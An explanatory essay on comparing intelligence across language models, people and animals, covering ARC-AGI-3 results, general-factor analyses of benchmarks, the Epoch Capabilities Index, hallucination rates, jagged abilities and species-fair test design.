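ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan. Humans can solve all of the games. That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

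That score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed much of the low score to the test software. Enabling two settings that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations roughly tripled its scores.

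ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, now reports scores for two setups. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves. The table gives the September scores for GPT-6 Astra from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December scores that Faisal reports.

| Model | Standard setup (%) | With provider adapter (%) |
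|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2 | not reported |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup, but the adapter adds 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score and nearly 48 to Gemini's. Gemini trails GPT-6 Astra by 13 points in one setup and by about two in the other. Which setup is fairer depends on whether a model's memory counts as part of the model, much as a tester might ask whether a person may take notes.

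AI has made real progress with either setup. In under a year, it went from almost complete failure to matching people on unfamiliar games. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The action count measures efficiency, as Chollet wanted, and the result is evidence against the view that such models only repeat what they have memorised.

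An action count still doesn't measure the efficiency in Chollet's formula, which divides by everything the system brought to the task, because the count starts when the game does and leaves out the model's training. CompressARC, a small system that ARC Prize honoured in 2025, learns from one puzzle at a time, with no earlier training, and solves 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1. By Chollet's definition it might be more intelligent than a model that scores twice as high after training on trillions of words, but a leaderboard ranks it far below. Counting a person's experience is just as difficult, because a person brings years of seeing and handling objects, and a brain that evolved to be ready to learn from them.

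An agent's score can also reflect its developer's work. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games. While playing, it tests guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions and records what it has confirmed or ruled out. Frieder attributes its performance to many complementary design and training choices. The system does learn new games, but its developer had already worked out a good way to learn them. Chollet had made a similar point about a program written to solve one IQ question, which shows the engineer's intelligence rather than the program's.

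The range of tasks is also narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzles may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. The comparison is also built to favour people at first, since the designers keep tasks that humans can solve and look for ones that AI can't. When AI catches up, they make a new version. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. This is a sensible way to find AI's remaining weaknesses, but a test made up of tasks that bees can do and people can't would, in the same way, rank bees above people.

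### What the definitions achieve

A definition can be useful even if it is impossible to calculate. Legg and Hutter compare theirs with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is roughly a sequence with no pattern that would let a program compress it. Nobody can check for every possible pattern, so in practice people run a limited set of tests. If passing those tests were the definition, someone could construct a sequence with a hidden pattern that passed them all, and it would count as random. Chollet's definition similarly gives a reason to doubt that a perfect score on ARC-AGI is conclusive, and it identifies what else to record, namely the system's prior knowledge and how much practice it had.

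Writing down a formula also exposes the choices behind a ranking. Leike and Hutter could prove that universal intelligence depends on the reference machine only because Legg and Hutter had defined the measure exactly. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) concludes more broadly that claims of artificial general intelligence are undefined, rather than false, until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them and what resources the system may use. To compare a language model with a bee, a researcher could specify several reasonable sets of task weights and calculate both scores under each. If one scored higher under every set, the ranking wouldn't depend on which of those sets was chosen. If the order changed, the researcher would at least know which weights produced each order.

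## Do AI systems differ along one general ability?

Language models suit a single scale better than any group of animals does. They can all attempt the same written tests, and testers don't have to account for differences in hunger or anatomy. Their scores on different tests also tend to rise together, so a model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming and general knowledge too. When one model beats another on every test, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights, so their order doesn't depend on the choice of weights, as it can with universal intelligence.

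### From a table of scores to one number

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Then they find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, called the first principal component. If it accounts for nearly all the variance in the table, one number per model is enough to reconstruct most of the scores.

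*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies principal component analysis to the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounts for 90% of the variance in the rescaled scores (4.5 out of 5). Its weights on the five benchmarks are all between 0.44 and 0.46, so a model's position on it is almost the same as the plain average of its rescaled scores. If the weakest model, Llama 2 70B Chat, is placed at 0 and the strongest, o1-preview, at 100, GPT-4 is at 58.

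The 90% depends partly on how many benchmarks there are. If *K* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share is

*r* + (1 − *r*) / *K*

If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance across five benchmarks and 51% across forty. With five uncorrelated benchmarks, it would still explain 20%. Comparing these percentages across studies is therefore risky.

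Factor analysis, a related method, separates what the tests have in common from what is specific to each, and it can yield several factors instead of one.

### One factor or three?

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, an early study by Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), applied factor analysis to 29 models and 27 tasks and found three abilities rather than one. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance, predicting the next piece of text for 31%, and reasoning for 17%. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so a change that improves one ability may harm another. The three factors overlapped, though, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. Burnell and colleagues warn that the sample was small and the statistical fit somewhat poor.

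Ilić and Gignac (2023) used far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and had 591 left after removing near-copies. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40–50% for people. They had also expected four narrower factors but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

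They suggest some fairly ordinary reasons why the factor is stronger in models than in people. The tests were long, with a median of 300 questions, and models don't get tired, so luck had less effect on the scores. The set of tests was also narrower than a good human battery, and none tested spatial ability. Three of the 12 tests covered different areas of knowledge, but their scores correlated at 0.98 or more, so including all three was close to counting one test three times.

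The *ADELE technical blog* uses the conflict between these two results to argue that factor analysis needs a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble one for people. The choice of tests probably explains some of the conflict, since Burnell and colleagues included four tasks that measure text prediction itself, while Ilić and Gignac included none.

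Later studies mostly found one large factor. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues analysed about 100 public models and found that the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The paper presents this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

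Release dates could produce a general factor even if abilities were unrelated. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate among children because both increase with age. Newer models are likewise better at almost everything, so a table that mixes old and new models will show high correlations. Krakauer checked this by fitting a trend over time to each benchmark and analysing how far each model scored above or below it. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so dates explain some of the factor but not most of it.

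Krakauer also thinks the factor has been splitting into more than one. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from the year to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later models, which include the first "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

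His evidence that the general factor masked specialised abilities is also weaker than it looks. He subtracted the general factor from the five benchmarks and found that the leftovers had an average correlation of −0.24. But when the weights are nearly equal, each model's five leftovers must add up to about zero, so a high one has to be offset by low ones. This alone puts the average correlation near −0.25, whatever the models are like. The two positive correlations that remained, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school mathematics and programming, are more informative.

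### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the agreement between benchmarks to rank models publicly. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, but most models have scores on only some of them. A plain average would be unfair because older models were tested on easier benchmarks.

The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts models and benchmarks on one line. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The model's expected score is

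1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 160 should score 73% and one at 170 should score 88%. A computer searches for the values of capability (*C*), difficulty (*D*) and steepness (*a*) that best match all the known scores.

Researchers can use models tested on several benchmarks to work out how the benchmarks compare in difficulty. If the same models get 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder. Researchers can then place a new model tested only on the second benchmark on the same scale as an old one tested only on the first. Psychologists use a similar method, item response theory, to compare people who took different exams.

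The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. In the 11 November 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the gap was a quarter of the distance between the two reference models. Within a week, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

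These numbers rank models against one another but don't measure what a model at 174 can do in a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The distances between systems on the ECI are less certain than their order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The S-shaped curve in the ECI's formula determines the spacing, and a scale with one part stretched would fit the scores just as well if the curves were reshaped to match. This matters because the index is meant partly to detect whether AI progress is speeding up, and a sudden acceleration on one version of the scale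 could be steady progress on another.

### Guessing

When a model lacks the information to answer a question, it can guess or decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models do each with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. A model's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers it gives divided by the number of questions it doesn't get right, including those it declines to answer. If two models each get 600 of 1,000 questions right, one with a rate of 59% gives 236 wrong answers and one with 4% gives 16.

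Those are the actual rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The table shows them beside scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. The figures come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), except for Argon's index score, which Artificial Analysis (2026) gave when it launched the current version of the index.

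| Model | Intelligence Index | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 62 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 60 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 59 | 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 57 | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 50 | 4 |

The left-hand column does not reliably predict the right-hand one. The index includes hallucination, but with a weight of only 5%. If that part of the score is 100 minus the hallucination rate, the 55-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Argon accounts for less than three points on the index.

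The choice of tests and weights has already changed how two models rank. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53, and attributed Argon's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. In October the firm replaced several of the tests and changed the weights, after which GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Argon 50. Both versions are sensible summaries of what customers use models for.

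Declining the right questions takes ability, because the model has to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. But guessing may also be partly a habit, since students guess more in exams that don't penalise wrong answers, and developers can train a model to be more or less cautious. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and be useless, so the rate means little without the number of correct answers, on which GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Fable 5.2. Still, for someone who asks about a drug dose and can't check the answer, the difference between 59% and 4% could matter more than 12 points on the index.

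### Jaggedness

A system is jagged when some of its abilities are much stronger than others, in a pattern people wouldn't expect from a human. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that business-school professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

Uneven abilities within each model are compatible with a strong general factor. The factor describes how models differ from one another, and the rescaling removes each benchmark's average before the analysis. If every model were excellent at algebra and terrible at reading clocks, with the better ones slightly better at both, a single factor could account for all the variance even though every model's abilities were uneven.

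Gaps in the training data are one likely cause. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of new, randomly scrambled boards, but it failed on a board one move from the solution and on a board already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

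Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. The model was trained on hard puzzles and almost no easy ones, whereas a person learns the easy ones first. Adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix this failure, but a developer first has to notice that they are missing, which is much harder when the data is a large part of the internet. Bhatia's model is tiny and was trained on only one game, so it shows how jaggedness can arise but doesn't establish how much of the jaggedness in large models has this cause.

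Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a more general theory. Training makes a limited number of adjustments to a model, and most of them go toward whatever helps most with the training goal. Abilities that matter little to that goal improve slowly unless they share mechanisms with an ability that matters a lot. Shu and Wei measure jaggedness as the variance of the gains across abilities. Gains of 10, 10 and 10 give a jaggedness of 0, while gains of 20, 10 and 0 have the same average but give about 67. The theory makes testable predictions, such as that uneven adjustment early in training leads to uneven abilities later. But its measure also depends on the units used to score each ability. Doubling the scale for one ability changes the jaggedness without changing the model, and Shu and Wei concede that no choice of scales is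 standard.

Developers' priorities are a third candidate. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind the ECI. The first component explained about half the variance. The second was much smaller and only borderline significant, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models that scored high on it were good at working through tasks on a computer but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness". This fitted Anthropic's focus at the time on agents that write software.

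Epoch AI then considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat better evidence. A good test would be a benchmark unlike anything in the training data, but outsiders don't know what that data contains.

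Some apparent jaggedness may come from the test instead of the model, as OpenAI argued about GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### Why the factor doesn't extend to bees

The general factor among language models describes differences within that group and can't be used to rank the group against another. The same is true of the general factors that Ilić and Gignac mention in orangutans, dogs and deer.

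Language models are also unusually uniform. Krakauer points out that they are not independent samples, because developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train on overlapping text, and tune their models to do well on known benchmarks. Any of these practices, none of which applies to bees, could make the models' scores rise together.

If Epoch added the board game go to its index, AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best go players, would rank near the top of the index based on that one score. The curves for the other benchmarks would then predict excellent results in law and science, although AlphaGo can't read the questions. Skill at one task is a good sign of skill at others among language models because of how developers make them, but AlphaGo's developers made it differently.

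People don't fit on a single scale either. In the index, the expected score on every benchmark rises with capability, *C*, so a person with a higher *C* than a model should be expected to do better on every benchmark. In the spring of 2026, people were far ahead of the leading models on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the same models did better than most people on graduate-level science questions. No single value of *C* for people is consistent with both results.

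A defender of the index can accept all this and reply that it was only meant to predict what language models do. A factor can be useful for prediction without explaining anything, just as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. Krakauer makes the same distinction between a statistical *g*, which summarises scores, and a psychological *g*, a real capacity that produces them. The evidence for a statistical *g* in AI is decent. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. According to notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the combined capability score predicts METR's results better than a typical single benchmark does. A few single benchmarks did better still, but they had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, so this may be luck. Ruan and colleagues also found that simpler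 tests could predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent.

The reply seems right about models, though a prediction can fail when a developer changes what it trains for. GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on the Intelligence Index over GPT-6 Astra but nothing on the same firm's index of coding agents. The reply is less useful for comparisons that include animals. A barometer set for sea level indicates storms every day on a mountaintop because the air pressure there is always low. A climber can correct for the altitude because physicists know how pressure changes with height. Nobody has a comparable correction for bees, which have not been tested on any of the 41 benchmarks.

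## When is a test fair to an animal, a person and a machine?

A bee's failure on one of those benchmarks would show only that bees can't read. Most unfair tests are harder to spot. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines should separate performance from competence, as linguists and child psychologists have done for decades. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form and has made a performance error, whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the competence to do so.

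Babies may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. When researchers stage a puppet show in which one object rests on a surface and another floats in mid-air, babies stare longer at the floating one, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers don't learn to talk, but that may simply be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn it is much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak.

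### Failures and successes that mislead

For years dogs seemed to lack object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. In one standard test, an experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container to a spot the dog can't see, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the reward. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) attributes this to the container distracting the dogs, who keep track of it instead of the reward. Results from other tasks now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

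Voudouris and colleagues compare this with the trouble that language models have had adding large numbers. Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens. If the software splits numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 234567 becomes 234 and 567, so the groups don't line up by place value. Starting from the right turns 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567, which does line up. This can greatly improve a model's arithmetic, so the low scores came partly from the format.

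An animal can also pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, answered sums by tapping his hoof. He could do it even when his trainer was away, and an official inquiry in 1904 accepted his abilities as real. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for tiny changes of expression that showed him when to stop tapping. Pfungst couldn't hide these changes in his own face even when he tried.

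Some image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, have a similar weakness. They can match people on ordinary photographs, but many label a cat as an elephant if it has the texture of elephant skin. They had relied on surface features that usually go with the object. When Geirhos and colleagues trained such programs on images in which texture didn't indicate the object, the programs learned to use shape. A claim about competence therefore has to specify whether it is about one trained program or about what a program of the same design could learn.

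Finding the right control experiment can take years, even in research on people. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, describes a 2007 study in which infants watched one puppet push a climber up a hill and another push it down. Nearly all of them then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful characters. In 2012 a rival group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill. When they moved the bounce to the scene where the climber was pushed down, infants preferred the puppet that pushed it down. The lead researcher of the original study disputed this. In 2024 a repeat of the study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

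Mitchell thinks this kind of back-and-forth is too rare in AI research. She also argues that researchers lack adequate methods to measure machine cognition, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

### Adapting the test

Animal researchers call a comparison species-fair if it allows for differences in the animals' senses, bodies and motivation. Firestone extends the idea to machines. One method is to give a machine human limits. Engineers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet a classifier gives it a different label. Elsayed and colleagues looked for alterations that would still work if the classifier saw the picture through a simulated human retina. To make this classifier label a cat as a dog, they had to add features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the picture only briefly tended to call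 it a dog.

Researchers can also give people a machine's limits. One classifier labels a meaningless pattern of black and white bars "crossword puzzle". The program has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and "meaningless bars" isn't on it. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a list too, the people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

In other cases, each test-taker needs different materials. Ullman and colleagues cut photographs into smaller and smaller patches, and found that people's accuracy collapsed at a certain size while the machines' accuracy declined gradually. This difference seemed to show that people recognise objects in a fundamentally different way, but the researchers had chosen the patches by testing people. When another team chose patches by testing a machine, that machine's accuracy collapsed too.

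Each adaptation helps the test-taker but makes the results harder to compare. With separate patches, researchers can compare how accuracy declines, but not who recognises more of the same pictures. *Challenges and Promises of Big Team Comparative Cognition*, by Alessandroni, Altschul and colleagues, describes the same difficulty in multi-species projects. A 15-minute wait between trials may suit a fish in an aquarium but not a monkey in a testing box. If each species gets its own waiting time, cues and reward, those differences may cause some of the difference in scores.

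Giving everyone the same test isn't neutral. In 2012 Salwiczek and colleagues offered animals two plates with equal amounts of food. The experimenters took one plate away if the animal didn't eat from it first, so the animal had to start with that plate to eat from both. Adult cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off larger fish, did better than chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys. The researchers had based the task on a choice that wrasse face every day, between passing fish that leave if they have to wait and local fish that stay.

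Alessandroni and colleagues discuss a compromise in which researchers compare species first on tasks that are as identical as possible, and then on versions adapted to each species. If the species rank in the same order both times, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the task format. If the order changes, the researchers have learned something about what each species needs, but they have to decide which version counts before they can rank the species.

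A fair test depends on instructions as much as on materials. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", a reader has to match "are" with "keys" across a nested clause. Earlier experiments suggested that language models do this less reliably than people. Andrew Lampinen pointed out in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024) that the people had received instructions and training, while the models got only the sentences. Lampinen added a simple prompt, which gave the models far less guidance than the people had received. Large models then did better than the people, and also handled deeper nesting than the people had been tested on. Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data suggested that people might have started out no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

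Some differences remain even after this kind of care. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to do this, and all stayed at or near chance. The test format seems unlikely to explain the failure, since the pictures were simple, there were only two possible answers, and even ducklings can do similar tasks. On one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

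Kim and colleagues saw this as a fundamental weakness of networks that pass information only forwards. But in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) returned to visual reasoning tasks and concluded that feedback might not be necessary for them. Firestone cites an earlier version of their work as an inefficient, brute-force solution. The remaining difference is therefore mainly in how much training the networks need, and it is still large.

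### Right answers, unintended rules

An AI system can also get the right answer on a fair-looking test in a way the designers didn't intend. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) looked for this with ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles similar to ARC-AGI-1 but simpler. Each puzzle depends on one of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The researchers asked three models from 2025 for both the finished grid and the rule behind it, then compared their answers with those people had given in an earlier study.

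In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a stack. A person and Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote almost exactly that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. The models received the grids as digits, each standing for a colour, so the colours had a numerical order that the designers meant to be irrelevant. Gemini's rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

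The table shows how often each test-taker produced the correct grid, and how often those correct grids came with the intended rule. The models had a medium reasoning budget and could run code.

| Test-taker | Correct grids (%) | Intended rule, among correct grids (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4 | 72.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0 | 80.3 |
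| People | 73 | 91.1 |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but a considerably smaller share of its rules were the intended ones. Mitchell, who worked on the study, puts that share at about 70% for the models and 90% for people.

The human figure is uncertain because it leaves out the 18.8% of people's correct answers that came with an unclear rule or no rule. It would be about 93% if all those answers were based on the intended rule, and 74%, about the same as o3 and Gemini, if none were. The formats also differed. People saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't have used the numerical order of the colours. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might also take shortcuts if given digits.

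The models' accuracy fell sharply when they received pictures. OpenAI's o3 got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of all the puzzles. It often identified the transformation correctly but got something else wrong, such as the size of the grid. Accuracy therefore understated the model's grasp of the concepts when it received pictures and overstated it in the other format.

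The rule a model states may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rules matched the grids in more than 90% of the cases they examined. This makes the rules useful evidence, although a model could still produce a grid one way and then describe a different rule that fits it.

These models are now well behind the best. Beger and colleagues didn't examine the rules of newer ones, but they did run a small test on GPT-5.2, replacing the digits with symbols such as "&" and "@". The change should make no difference to someone who understands the puzzle. Average accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 over two runs fell from 79% to 65%, which suggests that the model had come to rely partly on the usual digits.

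Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested newer models whose weights anyone can download. They created 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. This inconsistency could come from shortcuts that work on some grids, or from slips. A solver who knew every rule but made mistakes at random on one grid in ten would complete all ten grids in about 35% of the puzzles.

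Mondorf and colleagues also examined activity inside the model. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar activity even when they looked different. The activity grouped more strongly by operation than by ConceptARC's own concepts. The model therefore seems to form abstractions, though not quite the ones the designers intended, and the researchers haven't established that it uses them to solve the puzzles. Neither study measured how often the leading commercial models of late 2026 find the intended rule.

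### Transitive inference

Transitive inference is the step from "A beats B" and "B beats C" to "A beats C". Experimenters can test it without words by training an animal to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then offering it B and D, which it has never seen together. Choosing A over E would prove little, because choosing A always brings a reward and choosing E never does. B and D are better test items because each is rewarded in one training pair and unrewarded in another.

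Pigeons, monkeys and several other animals tend to choose B over D, but this doesn't prove that they worked out the order. Choosing A always brings food when A appears with B, so the animal soon stops trying B in that pair, and most of its later choices of B bring food. It may take longer to learn to avoid D when D appears with C, so its choices of D go unrewarded more often. An animal that only keeps track of rewards could therefore end up preferring B. One control is to add extra trials of D against E until D has brought more food than B. If the animal still chooses B over D, the reward explanation becomes much weaker.

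A language model needs different controls. If the items are called A to E, the model could answer from alphabetical order. If they are an elephant, a dog and a mouse, it could answer from what it has read about animals. If the statements always appear in order, it could pick whichever name came first. A better test would use invented names and shuffle the statements. Even then, the model has all the statements in its prompt, while the pigeon has to remember hundreds of trials, so success may require less of the model.

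Sunayana Rane and colleagues (2025) used transitive inference as the case study in a paper on what AI testers can learn from animal research. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* credits them, along with Voudouris and colleagues, with emphasising carefully designed tests that avoid human-centred assumptions. Transitive inference is a suitable case study because the same choice can come from reward history, word order or actual inference, and telling these apart requires different controls for a pigeon than for a model.

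### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance, the requirement that a score mean the same thing for every group, has a formal definition. A test item satisfies it if

P(*X* = *x* | *θ*, *G*) = P(*X* = *x* | *θ*)

for every score *x*, ability *θ* and group *G*. In words, if a tester already knows someone's ability, learning which group they belong to doesn't change the chance of any score.

The S-shaped (logistic) curve from Epoch's index, with a steepness of 1, can show what happens when an item isn't invariant. Suppose a person and a language model both have an ability of 1. The item has a difficulty of 0 for the person, who sees a picture, but 2 for the model, which gets a long string of digits. The person's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − 0))), or 73%. The model's is 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − 2))), or 27%. A tester who assumed a difficulty of 0 for both would put the model's ability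 at −1, two units too low.

A tester can't detect the mistake from the scores on this item. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the result, so a test-taker who is two units less able gets the same scores as one whose test is two units harder. Adding a second item helps only if the tester knows which item is fair. For example, both test-takers might have a 73% chance of getting the new item right. If the new item is fair, they are equally able and the old one is biased against the model, but if the old item is fair, the model is less able and the new one is biased in its favour. Testers of people use "anchor" items, which they have good reason to think are equally hard for every group. It isn't clear what could anchor a test for bees, people and language models.

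Real scores on ConceptARC show a similar pattern. People and o3 had nearly the same overall accuracy, but on puzzles about cleaning up a messy grid, people got 89% right and o3 got 47%. On counting puzzles, o3 led by 80% to 61%. If the puzzles measured one ability and were equally hard for both, whoever was more able would lead on both kinds. Beger and colleagues point out that a clean-up puzzle usually requires reproducing a whole grid, while a counting puzzle often needs only a short row. The output format may therefore make clean-up puzzles harder for the model. Alternatively, the puzzles may measure several abilities, in which case the test could be fair even though people lead on one kind and o3 leads on the other.

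Sühr, Dorner and colleagues compared people's and models' answers item by item in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023). They found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. The models' answers also didn't separate into the five personality factors found in human samples. A model's "extraversion" score therefore can't mean the same thing as a person's.

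Strugatski and Alexandron (2025) fitted a statistical model to students' answers on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had unusual patterns of right and wrong answers by comparison. The difference was large enough to help detect cheating. Two test-takers with the same total may therefore have found different questions hard. These results are evidence against using human norms to interpret a model's score, but they don't show that every test fails, so researchers would have to check each one.

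### Bias in both directions

People readily see human qualities in animals and machines. Mitchell showed her audience pictures of a smiling baby, monkey and robot. The baby was probably happy, but in monkeys that expression signals terror, and the robot was making a programmed movement. Fluent language creates a similar impression, so people may assume that a chatbot that passes a medical exam has a doctor's other abilities.

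Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns against the opposite mistake of judging animals and machines by a standard that real people don't meet. Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", because it combines a human-centred standard with an inflated idea of human ability. In some comparisons, children sat on a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers through a plastic screen. The experimenters were human, so only the children were tested by members of their own species. These differences are a reason for caution about the children's large lead on Herrmann and colleagues' social tasks.

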